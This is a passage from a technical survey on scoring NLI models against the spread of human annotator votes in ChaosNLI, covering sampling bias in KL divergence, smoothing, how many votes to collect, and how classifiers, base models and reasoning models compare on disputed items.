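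The human baseline shows how low a score could reasonably go. Nie and colleagues collected another 100 votes per item from new annotators on 200 random items from each part of ChaosNLI, and scored one set of votes against the other. The KL was 0.041 for SNLI and 0.038 for MNLI. These figures are averages over all levels of agreement. Dividing the 200 items into thirds would leave fewer than 70 per group, so a human baseline for each group would have wide confidence intervals. Evaluators without a second round of votes can score one half of the existing votes against the other, if they smooth zero counts and score the models against the same reference half.

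A group mean needs a measure of the spread within the group, such as the standard deviation or the quartiles. The cautious model's mean of 0.238 on disputed items combines 0.367 for parachute with 0.109 for "Sorry". It does much better on "Sorry" because annotators used all three labels, and the model's fixed distribution also gives probability to all three. A count of the items on which a model does worse than the uniform guess is also useful. The confident model does worse on both disputed items but on neither of the clear ones. The cautious model beats the uniform guess on all four, though by only 0.017 on "Sorry".

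## How many votes does each item need?

A KL score compares a model's predictions with the votes of the people who happened to label an item. Another hundred people would have voted slightly differently, and another five might have voted very differently. Averaging over many items doesn't remove the effect of this chance variation, which raises every model's average KL. The increase is larger on disputed items than on clear ones, so it can create a difference between the two groups that has nothing to do with the model.

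### Why a small sample raises KL

Let *π* stand for the vote shares that an unlimited number of annotators from the same pool would give an item, and *p* for the shares among the *n* people who voted. An evaluator wants KL(*π*‖*q*) but can only compute KL(*p*‖*q*), which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy H(*p*). The cross-entropy is right on average, because a label's average share over many samples is its true share. The entropy is too low on average, so KL(*p*‖*q*) is too high. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* that this happens because entropy is a concave function of the shares. For example, if an item is evenly split between two labels, two voters agree half the time, giving an entropy of zero, and disagree half the time, giving the true entropy of 0.693. The average is about 0.347, half the true value.

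Subtracting the true KL from the average measured one leaves

average KL(*p*‖*q*) − KL(*π*‖*q*) = H(*π*) − average H(*p*)

To find the size of this excess, expand H(*p*) around *π* to second order. The first-order terms average to zero, which leaves −½ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *π*ᵢ)²/*π*ᵢ. The average of (*p*ᵢ − *π*ᵢ)² is the variance of a share among *n* votes, *π*ᵢ(1 − *π*ᵢ)/*n*, so the excess is approximately

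½ Σ (1 − *π*ᵢ)/*n* = (*K* − 1)/(2*n*)

Here *K* is the number of labels that at least some annotators would choose.

The formula is easy to check on an item whose true split is 60-40. Five votes are unanimous in 8.8% of samples (entropy 0), split 4-1 in 33.6% (0.500 nats), and split 3-2 in 57.6% (0.673 nats). The average entropy is 0.556, against a true entropy of 0.673, so the exact excess is 0.117, compared with 0.1 from the formula.

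### The effect on a breakdown

The excess on an item is the same for every model because the model's distribution *q* cancels out. If two models are scored against the same votes, the difference between their scores is therefore right on average, however few the votes. But the excess varies between items. The table treats the shares among the hundred votes on each of the four running items as the true shares.

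| Item | Labels in use | Formula, 5 votes | Exact excess, 5 votes | Exact excess, 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones (N93 E7) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.005 |
| Pistols (E94 N5 C1) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
| Parachute (E50 N50) | 2 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.005 |
| "Sorry" (E48 C40 N12) | 3 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.010 |

The excess is zero on an item where everyone would agree. The formula overstates the excess for the pistols item because five voters will rarely include the one person in a hundred who chooses contradiction.

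With five votes per item, a perfect model would score about 0.10 on the two clear items and 0.17 on the two disputed ones, so it would seem to handle disagreement worse. Few votes also change the ratios between models. On the clear items, the confident model from the four-item example has a true mean KL of 0.032 and the cautious model 0.328, about ten times as high. Against five votes they would average 0.135 and 0.431, so the difference is still 0.296 but the ratio falls to about three. With a hundred votes the excess is about 0.01 at most, so it hardly affects a breakdown of ChaosNLI.

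Kohli's scores against 20 held-out votes agree with the theory. For three labels, the formula predicts that they will be 0.04 higher than scores against 100 votes. The actual increase was 0.035, both for the classifier trained on vote distributions and for one trained with label smoothing.

An evaluator could try to subtract the excess. The Miller–Madow correction adds (*K* − 1)/(2*n*) to the entropy of the sample, which lowers KL by the same amount, but *K* is hard to choose. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which estimates entropy from five sampled answers, uses the number of distinct answers that appeared. With this method, the headphones item would get no correction 70% of the time, because its five votes would be unanimous. The average correction would be 0.030, less than a third of the true excess. Setting *K* to 3 for every item overcorrects those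 on which everyone agrees, subtracting 0.2 from their KL.

The correction works better with more votes because fewer labels go missing, which leaves less to correct. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) gives ln(1 + (*K* − 1)/*n*) as an upper limit on the shortfall in entropy for *K* labels and *n* votes. For three labels, this limit is 0.336 with five votes, 0.095 with 20 and 0.020 with 100.

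### The human baseline

Nie and colleagues obtained a human baseline from a second group of annotators, with a KL divergence of 0.0411 on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI and 0.0381 on the MNLI part.

Some of this is sampling noise, which comes from both sets of votes. For *K* labels, the target votes raise the score by about (*K* − 1)/200, and the votes used as the prediction add about the same amount because they differ from the true shares. Sampling alone should therefore give a KL of about 0.02 for three labels and about 0.01 for two. The published figures are about twice the three-label value.

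Rare labels probably explain much of the rest. The approximation fails when a label gets only a vote or two, and Nie and colleagues don't say how they handled a label with votes in one set and none in the other. If one set splits 99-1, the other splits 100-0, and the evaluator replaces the zero by 10⁻¹⁰, the item's KL is 0.17. If this happened on a tenth of the items, it would add 0.017 to the average, which is most of the unexplained part.

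The Jensen–Shannon distance, which stays finite when a label has no votes, supports this explanation. Two samples of 100 votes from the same population should be about 0.063 apart with three labels in use and 0.040 with two. Nie and colleagues report 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI, so their two groups of annotators differed only slightly more than random samples would. Kohli's data on the safety of chatbot conversations show the same contrast between the two measures. With ten votes per conversation, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the full panel of more than 100 raters was 0.014, close to the 0.0125 that sampling predicts for two labels. The KL divergence was 0.32, about six times the predicted 0.05.

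The groups may also have differed for reasons other than chance. Nie and colleagues excluded the first group's voters from the second, and the new voters could have had somewhat different habits. The two groups' majority labels matched on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but many of these items are so close to a tie that chance alone would change some majorities.

A model can beat the human baseline, which is the score of a hundred-vote poll used as a forecast. A model that predicted the true shares exactly would score about 0.01 against a hundred votes, because its prediction would contain no sampling noise. A KL below 0.04 therefore does not mean that a model understands the sentences better than people do.

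### Simulated classifiers made from 20 votes

Baan and colleagues needed a similar reference point for DistCE, their total variation measure. For each item in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, they drew 20 of the 100 votes and treated the label shares as the prediction of a classifier as good as one could realistically hope for. They built two such classifiers and scored both against all 100 votes. Total variation suits such small samples because KL is infinite when a sample misses a label that some annotators chose, and 20 random votes miss a label with 5% of the votes about 36% of the time.

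Baan and colleagues made a histogram of each classifier's errors (DistCE scores) across the items and measured the KL divergence between the histograms. It was 0.004 between the two simulated classifiers, 0.688 between a simulated classifier and RoBERTa, and 0.611 after temperature scaling. These figures are not comparable with the human baseline of 0.04, because they compare two histograms of errors instead of votes and predictions. The simulated classifiers share some votes with the target they are scored against, so they score a little better than an independent poll of 20 people would. Their typical distance from the full vote is about 0.08 for an evenly split item, while RoBERTa's average over all items was 0.26.

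An evaluator can also express a model's accuracy as the number of human votes per item that would be equally accurate. Li and colleagues use squared error, for which the expected error of *m* random votes is exactly *J*/*m*. Here *J* is the average over items of 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ², and *p*ᵢ is the human probability of label *i*. They had 32 language models each choose a label for every item and treated the choices as votes. The resulting label shares were as close to the human distribution as 2.3 human votes on MNLI items and 3.75 on SNLI items. They estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4 and 4.0 votes, because the models tend to make the same errors.

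### How many votes does training need?

Votes can also serve as training targets, which may require a different number of votes. Kohli divided the 3,113 ChaosNLI items into 2,179 for training, 467 for validation and 467 for testing. Kohli drew between 3 and 100 votes for each training item, used the share for each label as the target, and fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base, a classifier that had already learned NLI from single labels. Each setting had 25 runs, combining five random draws of votes with five model seeds (different random starts for training). The last two columns show how much of the gain from majority labels to 100 votes each setting achieved.

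| Votes per training item | KL | Entropy correlation | Share of KL gain | Share of correlation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0.482 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.569 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.588 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 0.608 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 0.633 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.648 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.652 | 100% | 100% |

Kohli's explanation is that KL depends mostly on the share of the leading label, which a few votes estimate well, while entropy also depends on the smaller shares, which take more votes to estimate. At three votes, the gap between the two measures was 32 percentage points with another classifier, RoBERTa-large, and 28 points on a set of safety ratings. The exact thresholds are less certain, because at 10 votes the share of the KL gain ranged from 87% to 95% across model seeds, and the share of the correlation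 gain from 65% to 80%.

Kohli varied only the training votes and always tested against all 100, so these results do not show that three votes are enough to evaluate a model. The validation items, used to decide when to stop training, also kept all their votes, so a project that could collect only 10 votes per item would probably do slightly worse than the results in the table. A classifier can learn from noisy targets because it trains on thousands of items and errors in individual targets partly cancel, but in an evaluation the noise on each item adds to the score.

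Entropy correlation is also lower when each item has few evaluation votes. Kohli found that the entropy of a random subset of votes correlates with the entropy of all 100 at only 0.44 for 3 votes, 0.74 for 10 and 0.85 for 20. A model that reproduced the 100-vote entropies exactly would therefore score about 0.44 if evaluated against 3 votes per item. In the test against 20 held-out votes, the correlation for the classifier trained on vote shares fell from 0.643 to 0.577.

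### Dirichlet smoothing

Small samples often give zero votes to labels that some people would choose. Dirichlet smoothing adds a small constant α to the count *c*ᵢ of every label before dividing:

*p*ᵢ = (*c*ᵢ + α)/(*n* + *K*α)

In this formula, *K* is the number of available labels, here three. With α = 1/3, a 3-2-0 vote becomes (0.556, 0.389, 0.056) instead of (0.6, 0.4, 0). With α = 1, it becomes (0.5, 0.375, 0.125). Adding α is like giving each label α extra votes, so it matters less as real votes accumulate.

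Kohli applied this smoothing to the training targets, using one model seed and five draws of votes. With 10 votes per item and α = 1/3, KL fell from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 reached with 100 votes. The entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, but the increase was not statistically significant and left it below the 0.640 reached with 100 votes. With three votes per item, α = 1/3 barely changed KL, and α = 1 raised it from 0.160 to 0.209 because it added as many votes as there were real ones. Some of the benefit may come from the softer targets making training more stable rather than more accurate.

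Smoothing the evaluation votes is riskier. With α = 1/3, five unanimous votes become (0.889, 0.056, 0.056), and a model that correctly gives the label 0.99 is penalised. Even on average, the smoothed shares are closer to uniform than the true ones, which biases comparisons in favour of models with less confident predictions. Smoothing makes sense for a poll used as a forecast, as in the human baseline. Smoothing the 100-0 votes in the earlier example with α = 1/3 reduces the item's KL against 99-1 from 0.17 to about 0.01.

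Another way to use a few votes is to model the annotators' errors. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard choice, assumes that each item has one true label and treats dissent as error, which removes the information that a distribution score needs. Kohli tried it on the safety ratings, where the data identify each rater. In the set where nearly everyone rated every conversation, it gave more than 99% of the probability to one label on 98% of the items. With 10 votes, its KL from the full panel's votes was 4.29, compared with 0.32 for the plain vote shares.

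### More items or more votes?

A fixed budget of *T* votes can cover many items thinly or a few items well. If the goal is only to learn which of two models has the lower average KL, thin coverage is best in theory. The variance of the estimated difference is

(σ²_items + σ²_votes/*n*)/*N* = (*n*σ²_items + σ²_votes)/*T*

where *N* = *T*/*n* is the number of items, σ²_items is how much the true difference varies between items, and σ²_votes is the noise from a single vote. The variance is smallest at *n* = 1. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in practice. Rankings of systems were consistently more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents.

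Several simulation studies reach the opposite conclusion. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulator to existing rating data and found that 5 to 10 responses per item are too few for many common metrics. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, ran similar simulations for categorical labels, with KL among the metrics. They simulated one model that answers exactly as the annotators do and another with added noise, then measured how many ratings a significance test needs to tell them apart. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough on at least one metric, almost always with more than 10 per item. Metrics that use the whole distribution worked better with more votes on each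 item.

The disagreement comes partly from how the simulations were set up. Each model gives as many answers per item as there are annotators, so adding annotators improves the estimate of the model's distribution as well as the people's. An evaluator who reads the label probabilities directly already knows the model's distribution and would gain less from extra votes, so the finding applies better to models that the evaluator can only sample.

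The simulations also treat votes on different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled whole raters to account for this. On a large set of toxicity ratings, this raised the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference in KL from 500 to 2,500. On the safety conversations, the smallest number was 2,500, with 100 votes on each of 25 conversations. ChaosNLI has the same dependence, since its voters answered an average of about 92 items each. The released data contain only vote counts, so nobody can correct for it, and significance tests on ChaosNLI probably overstate significance somewhat.

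Collecting many votes per item has a clearer advantage when the aim is to describe the disagreement itself. In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the votes in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. The model assumes that each item has a hidden true class and estimates how often people confuse the classes. It recovered the boundaries between classes reasonably well from a few items with many votes, but not from many items with few votes.

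Breaking down scores by annotator agreement requires enough items in each group and enough votes on each item. Suppose an evaluator can buy 30,000 votes and wants five equal groups. The table uses an illustrative standard deviation of 0.3 for KL within each group and leaves out the extra spread caused by vote noise.

| Plan | Items per group | Standard error of a group's mean | Excess KL, two labels | Excess KL, three labels |
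|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 items, 100 votes each | 60 | 0.039 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 1,500 items, 20 votes each | 300 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 6,000 items, 5 votes each | 1,200 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

With five votes per item, the group means are precise but too high by different amounts, and items are hard to sort into the right groups. With 100 votes, the excess is negligible, but each mean is uncertain by about 0.04. Twenty votes is a reasonable compromise for KL, especially with the Miller–Madow correction, because a label that a tenth of people would choose gets no votes only 12% of the time. For entropy correlation, or if the evaluator has to set aside half the votes for grouping, 50 to 100 votes on fewer items would be safer.

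Items don't all need the same number of votes. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) studies training data in which some items get more annotations than others. An evaluator could do this with test data by collecting a few votes on each item in a large set, then many more on a sample from each agreement pattern. The sample should be random within each pattern and include unanimous items, which ChaosNLI leaves out.

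## How well do models match the votes where annotators disagree?

Recent models almost always choose the majority label on items where nearly all annotators agree. Every generation of models tested on ChaosNLI since 2020 has done much worse where the votes split. Accuracy on these disputed items has risen, but it is harder to tell whether the models' probabilities have also moved closer to the votes, because researchers turn model scores into probabilities in different ways and use "JSD" for two different measures.

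### Fine-tuned classifiers in 2020

The oldest results are now mostly of historical interest, but they include a KL score for each model. Nie and colleagues trained nine classifiers on SNLI and MNLI together (more than 900,000 labelled pairs) and compared their softmax probabilities with the hundred votes on each item. The table shows five of the nine. Accuracy is the share of items on which the classifier chose the majority label. The Jensen–Shannon column gives a distance, because Nie and colleagues take the square root of the divergence.

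| | SNLI part: KL | Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy | MNLI part: KL | Jensen–Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.468 | 0.244 | 70.2% | 0.665 | 0.313 | 51.0% |
| BERT-base | 0.481 | 0.235 | 72.9% | 0.720 | 0.306 | 55.9% |
| BERT-large | 0.502 | 0.230 | 73.8% | 0.845 | 0.315 | 56.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.505 | 0.229 | 75.4% | 0.781 | 0.307 | 59.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.494 | 0.221 | 78.7% | 0.870 | 0.311 | 63.5% |
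| Uniform guess | 0.546 | 0.383 | 53.7% | 0.356 | 0.302 | 46.3% |
| Second group of annotators | 0.041 | 0.061 | 94% | 0.038 | 0.070 | 86% |

(The accuracy given for the uniform guess is that of always answering with the most common label.)

On the MNLI part, all nine classifiers had a worse KL divergence than the uniform guess, with scores from 0.665 to 0.885. RoBERTa-large gave the annotators' votes about 40% less probability, on average, than the uniform guess did. On the SNLI part, all nine beat the uniform guess, but only slightly. The SNLI results look much better under Jensen–Shannon distance, which penalizes confident mistakes less, but no classifier beat the uniform guess on MNLI under that measure either.

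More accurate classifiers did not reliably match the votes better. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy but the best KL on both the SNLI and MNLI parts. The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet were more accurate than the base versions but had worse KL on MNLI, though their Jensen–Shannon distances on SNLI were slightly better. The likely reason is that a larger classifier fits its single training labels more closely and becomes more certain, which worsens the match most on MNLI, where the votes are more spread out.

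Nie and colleagues then combined the two parts and sorted the items into equal-sized bins by the entropy of the votes. Accuracy fell from about 90% in the clearest bin to about 50% in the most disputed one, where most classifiers stayed below 60%. The Jensen–Shannon distance also grew with entropy. When they trained RoBERTa-large on more data, its accuracy levelled off sooner in the clear bins than in the disputed ones. They concluded that most of the remaining errors on these benchmarks were on items that people also disputed, and doubted that comparing models by accuracy on such items was still useful.

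The fall in accuracy somewhat overstates how badly the models do. When the vote is nearly tied, the majority label depends partly on which annotators voted, and a second group of annotators reproduced it on only 86% of the MNLI items. KL avoids this problem because it doesn't require picking a majority label.

### Base models in 2024

In 2024, Madaan and colleagues tested six base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families on ChaosNLI, none of them fine-tuned on NLI. They measured accuracy against the original label from five votes and against the majority of the hundred new votes. The last row gives RoBERTa-large's 2020 scores for comparison.

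| | MNLI part: original label | Majority of 100 | SNLI part: original label | Majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa-large (2020) | 67.4% | 63.5% | 74.9% | 78.7% |

On the SNLI part, the largest Llama model was 11 percentage points less accurate than a 2020 classifier trained on hundreds of thousands of SNLI pairs. On the MNLI part, it was six points more accurate. All nine 2020 classifiers, including RoBERTa-large, matched the original MNLI labels better than they matched the new majority labels, which came from a larger group of annotators. Five of the six base models matched the new majority better. The classifiers had trained on labels collected in the same way as the original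 ones, so they probably picked up some habits of that small group of annotators. The base models had less exposure to those habits.

Accuracy again fell as the entropy of the votes rose. The fall was clear for the 405B model, but Llama 3.1 8B had similar accuracy across several of the bins. A weak model makes many mistakes even on clear items, so it has less accuracy to lose on disputed ones, and a steep fall can therefore be a sign of a better model.

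Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the 405B model's MNLI predictions that counted as errors, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one, the premise is that annexing Cuba is possible but the Cubans would dislike it, and the hypothesis is that the annexation is a great idea. The model predicted neutral, which 31 of 100 annotators also chose, while the other 69 chose contradiction. In another, the premise is that the speaker had preferred working on Liddy's campaign to working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. The model predicted entailment, which 66 annotators also chose, but the prediction counted as an error because the original label was neutral.

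The larger models also had better Jensen–Shannon scores, which contradicts the 2020 finding. All the models were closer to the votes than a uniform guess was, but much farther from them than a second group of people. To follow the score during training, the researchers trained two models of their own, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on two trillion tokens each. Both models' scores improved steadily. The smaller model's accuracy on the full MNLI and SNLI development sets never rose above chance in that run, so its score probably improved because it spread probability more plausibly, not because it judged individual pairs better.

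These scores may not be directly comparable with the 2020 figures. Madaan and colleagues call their measure a divergence, but they follow Nie and colleagues and reuse their human baseline, which is a distance. A distance of 0.30 corresponds to a divergence of only 0.09, so if the 2024 scores are divergences, comparing them with the 2020 distances would make the models look much closer to people than they are. The comparisons Madaan and colleagues make between model sizes and between stages of training hold either way.

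The researchers did not test why scale helped in 2024 but not in 2020. One plausible reason is that the 2020 classifiers were fine-tuned to be certain about single labels, which larger networks learn to do more thoroughly. Base models had no such training.

### Reasoning models in 2026

In the newest detailed comparison, Chen and colleagues scored seven open models on ChaosNLI, once when the models had to answer immediately and once after they had written a long chain of reasoning. Each cell in the table gives the score without reasoning, then the score with it. Lower JSD is better.

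| | MNLI accuracy | MNLI JSD | SNLI accuracy | SNLI JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 68.8% → 64.4% | 0.093 → 0.080 | 66.8% → 77.8% | 0.144 → 0.119 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66.6% → 68.9% | 0.082 → 0.077 | 61.5% → 75.0% | 0.133 → 0.123 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.4% → 67.2% | 0.080 → 0.072 | 68.9% → 76.4% | 0.127 → 0.115 |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 61.4% → 60.9% | 0.088 → 0.082 | 73.8% → 77.5% | 0.133 → 0.122 |
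| GLM-Z1-32B | 67.0% → 64.0% | 0.082 → 0.077 | 54.5% → 75.6% | 0.134 → 0.120 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 70.5% → 61.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 76.6% → 77.7% | 0.124 → 0.127 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.7% → 67.2% | 0.095 → 0.077 | 59.6% → 77.2% | 0.145 → 0.119 |

Reasoning improved JSD on both parts for six of the seven models and worsened it on both for Seed-OSS-36B. Accuracy rose for all seven on the SNLI part but fell for five of them on the MNLI part. For example, Qwen3-30B chose the majority label less often on MNLI after reasoning, although its probabilities moved closer to the votes.

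Chen and colleagues' scores are probably Jensen–Shannon divergences, as they mostly call them, although the formula in their appendix takes the square root, which would make the scores distances. If they were distances, the best MNLI score, 0.072, would almost equal the 0.070 between two groups of a hundred annotators. Such close agreement is implausible because the researchers divide each raw score by the sum of the three, which makes the models' probabilities nearly uniform. Squaring the published distances for the uniform guess also gives numbers very close to the models' scores.

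| | MNLI part | SNLI part |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess, distance (Nie and colleagues) | 0.302 | 0.383 |
| Uniform guess, distance squared | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| Seven models without reasoning | 0.077 to 0.095 | 0.124 to 0.145 |
| Seven models after reasoning | 0.072 to 0.083 | 0.115 to 0.127 |
| Second group of annotators, distance squared | 0.005 | 0.004 |

The match also holds for the part of ChaosNLI based on short stories, where the square of the average distance is 0.103 and the models score between 0.094 and 0.112 without reasoning. The published scores are therefore almost certainly divergences. The squares slightly understate the average divergences, because the average of squares is at least the square of the average. On this scale, the models are only a little better than a uniform guess and far from the human baseline.

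Dividing the scores by their sum may also explain part of the improvement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives the three labels of the "Sorry" item (48 votes for entailment, 12 for neutral and 40 for contradiction) raw scores of 16, 14 and 15 without reasoning, and 24, 12 and 15 after it. With the method of Chen and colleagues, the KL divergence falls from 0.103 to 0.052, but with an ordinary softmax it rises from 0.074 to 4.07. Moving probability towards a popular label usually brings a model closer to the votes if its probabilities were nearly uniform. If they were already confident, further certainty on a disputed item takes it further away. The finding that reasoning brings models closer to the votes may therefore depend on the method of normalisation. The researchers used a softmax to check their analysis of what causes the differences between scores, but not to check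 the comparison before and after reasoning.

### Giving one model another model's reasoning

When Chen and colleagues swapped reasoning texts among the seven models, they got 49 combinations of reader and text, each with an accuracy and a JSD for the whole dataset. They then fitted a simple model to each table of 49 scores:

*y*ᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average score, αᵢ is the effect of the model that reads the reasoning, βⱼ is the effect of the text it reads, and εᵢⱼ is what remains. Analysis of variance divides the variation in the scores among these sources. If each text led every model to the same accuracy, the text would explain 100% of the variation.

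The researchers did this for the full texts and after cutting each text at ten points. The table gives the percentage of variation the text explained, depending on how much of it the reader saw.

| Share of the reasoning shown | MNLI accuracy | MNLI JSD | SNLI accuracy | SNLI JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 32.4% | 16.6% |
| 80% | 38.3% | 7.0% | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 8.5% | 43.9% | 19.8% |
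| 100% | 99.5% | 8.7% | 98.6% | 22.2% |

The reasoning text's influence on accuracy rises sharply at the end, where the verdict usually comes. The text has much less influence on how the remaining probability is divided among the other labels. Chen and colleagues conclude that long reasoning determines the top answer but does not calibrate the distribution.

The JSD evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it look. When scores are divided by their sum, a model whose raw scores are all around 30 gets flatter probabilities than one whose scores are around 15, whatever the reasoning text. The reader would then explain most of the variation because of the size of its scores, not how it interprets sentences. With a softmax at a temperature of 10, the text's share rose from 8.7% to 13.3% and the reader's fell from 83.3% to 77.1%, so the pattern survived, but such a high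 temperature also flattens the probabilities. Spearman's ρ is better evidence because it compares the order in which the model ranks the three labels with their order in the votes, and neither method of normalisation changes the model's ranking. The text explained only 13.1% of the variation in ρ on the MNLI part and 3.3% on the SNLI part.

Percentages of variation also don't show how large the variation is. The seven models' JSD scores on MNLI after their own reasoning differ by only 0.011, so the reader accounts for most of a small difference.

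### Does training on verifiable answers hurt?

Chen and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning. The training that produces reasoning models may also affect their forecasts of disagreement. This training typically uses mathematics and programming problems and rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is right. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models of the DeepSeek-R1 series with chat models built from the same base models, at five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The chat models answered either directly or after a short chain of reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting).

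The models had to predict what proportion of people would call a post hate speech, see a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion in it, or prefer one of two chatbot answers. None of these tasks was NLI. Each question has only two possible labels, so the error is the difference between the predicted and actual share of one label, which equals the total variation distance. To test the models on the most disputed items, Ni and colleagues selected up to 200 per dataset on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. The table gives the average error on these items when the prompt contained no worked examples.

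| | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, short reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

On all five datasets, reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned briefly. On four of the five, they did better than chat models that answered directly, so the harm is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. With worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models had the largest average error on four of the five datasets. They beat the chat models in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons on disputed items. On a random sample of items, the results were mixed. Making the reasoning models think longer rarely helped.

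All the averages in the table are also worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would never be off by more than 0.167 because the minority share on these items lies between a third and a half. The 2020 classifiers also did worse than a forecast that ignored the text on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI. The 50% forecast is a reasonable standard only for the disputed group, since it would do badly on clear items.

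Ni and colleagues read 40 items on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while V3 took into account how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that R1 does this because it was trained on problems with one right answer. The sample is small and they did not test this explanation, but it fits the rest of their results, in which short reasoning helped models without such training.

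The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues found that a model's JSD usually improves when it reasons, subject to the reservation about normalisation. Ni and colleagues found that chat models improve when they reason, but that training on verifiable answers cancels some of that gain. Neither study compares a reasoning model with its chat counterpart on ChaosNLI, so how that training affects NLI forecasts is still unknown.

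### What scale adds

Separating accuracy from the match with the votes helps explain why the 2020 and 2024 results on model size disagree. In the experiments of Ni and colleagues, larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of the settings, but predicted the split on disputed items better in only 57%.

Newer results on ChaosNLI show a similar pattern in accuracy. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2026) tests 13 models on the MNLI part of the dataset to find a reliable NLI judge. It reports accuracy on all 1,599 items and on those where the leading label had at least 70%, 80% or 90% of the votes. These groups overlap, so the reported figures don't give accuracy on the disputed items alone. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers if the 70%, 80% and 90% groups contain 580, 289 and 57 items, so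 subtraction gives the accuracy for separate groups.

| Share of votes for the leading label | Below 70% (1,019 items) | 70–79% (291) | 80–89% (232) | 90% or more (57) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 38% | 45% | 56% | 70% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60% | 82% | 87% | 96% | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63% | 87% | 91% | 100% | 73% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66% | 88% | 93% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 68% |
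| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62% | 85% | 92% | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 84% | 91% | 98% | 71% |

All the models answered without a reasoning phase. The Qwen models improved greatly in every group from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. From 4 to 27 billion, they gained about five points in the two middle groups but only two on the items below 70%. Google's open Gemma 4 31B matched or beat all three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in every group.

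Models could still improve on the disputed items. The second group of annotators matched the majority label on 86% of all MNLI items. If they matched it on every item where the leading label had at least 70% of the votes, they must have matched it on about 78% of the others. That estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of 200 items, but it is well above the models' 58% to 66%.

### What commercial models get wrong together

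Kohli tested nine models on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All are now at least a generation old. Each model gave one label per item at temperature zero, so the study measures the labels models choose, not the probabilities they assign. On the MNLI items, accuracy ranged from 64.4% for GPT-4o-mini to 71.8% for the open model Qwen3-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 68.3%. On the SNLI items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 84.2%, more than five points above RoBERTa-large's score in 2020.

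The models tended to fail on the same items. All nine chose the wrong label on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Of these 51 items, 36 were in the most disputed third by entropy and 5 in the clearest third. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the same "wrong" label as the models, so many of these errors match the view of a minority of annotators. The errors also skewed toward contradiction, which the models chose on 26 of the 51 items, although it was the majority label on only 16.5% of all items.

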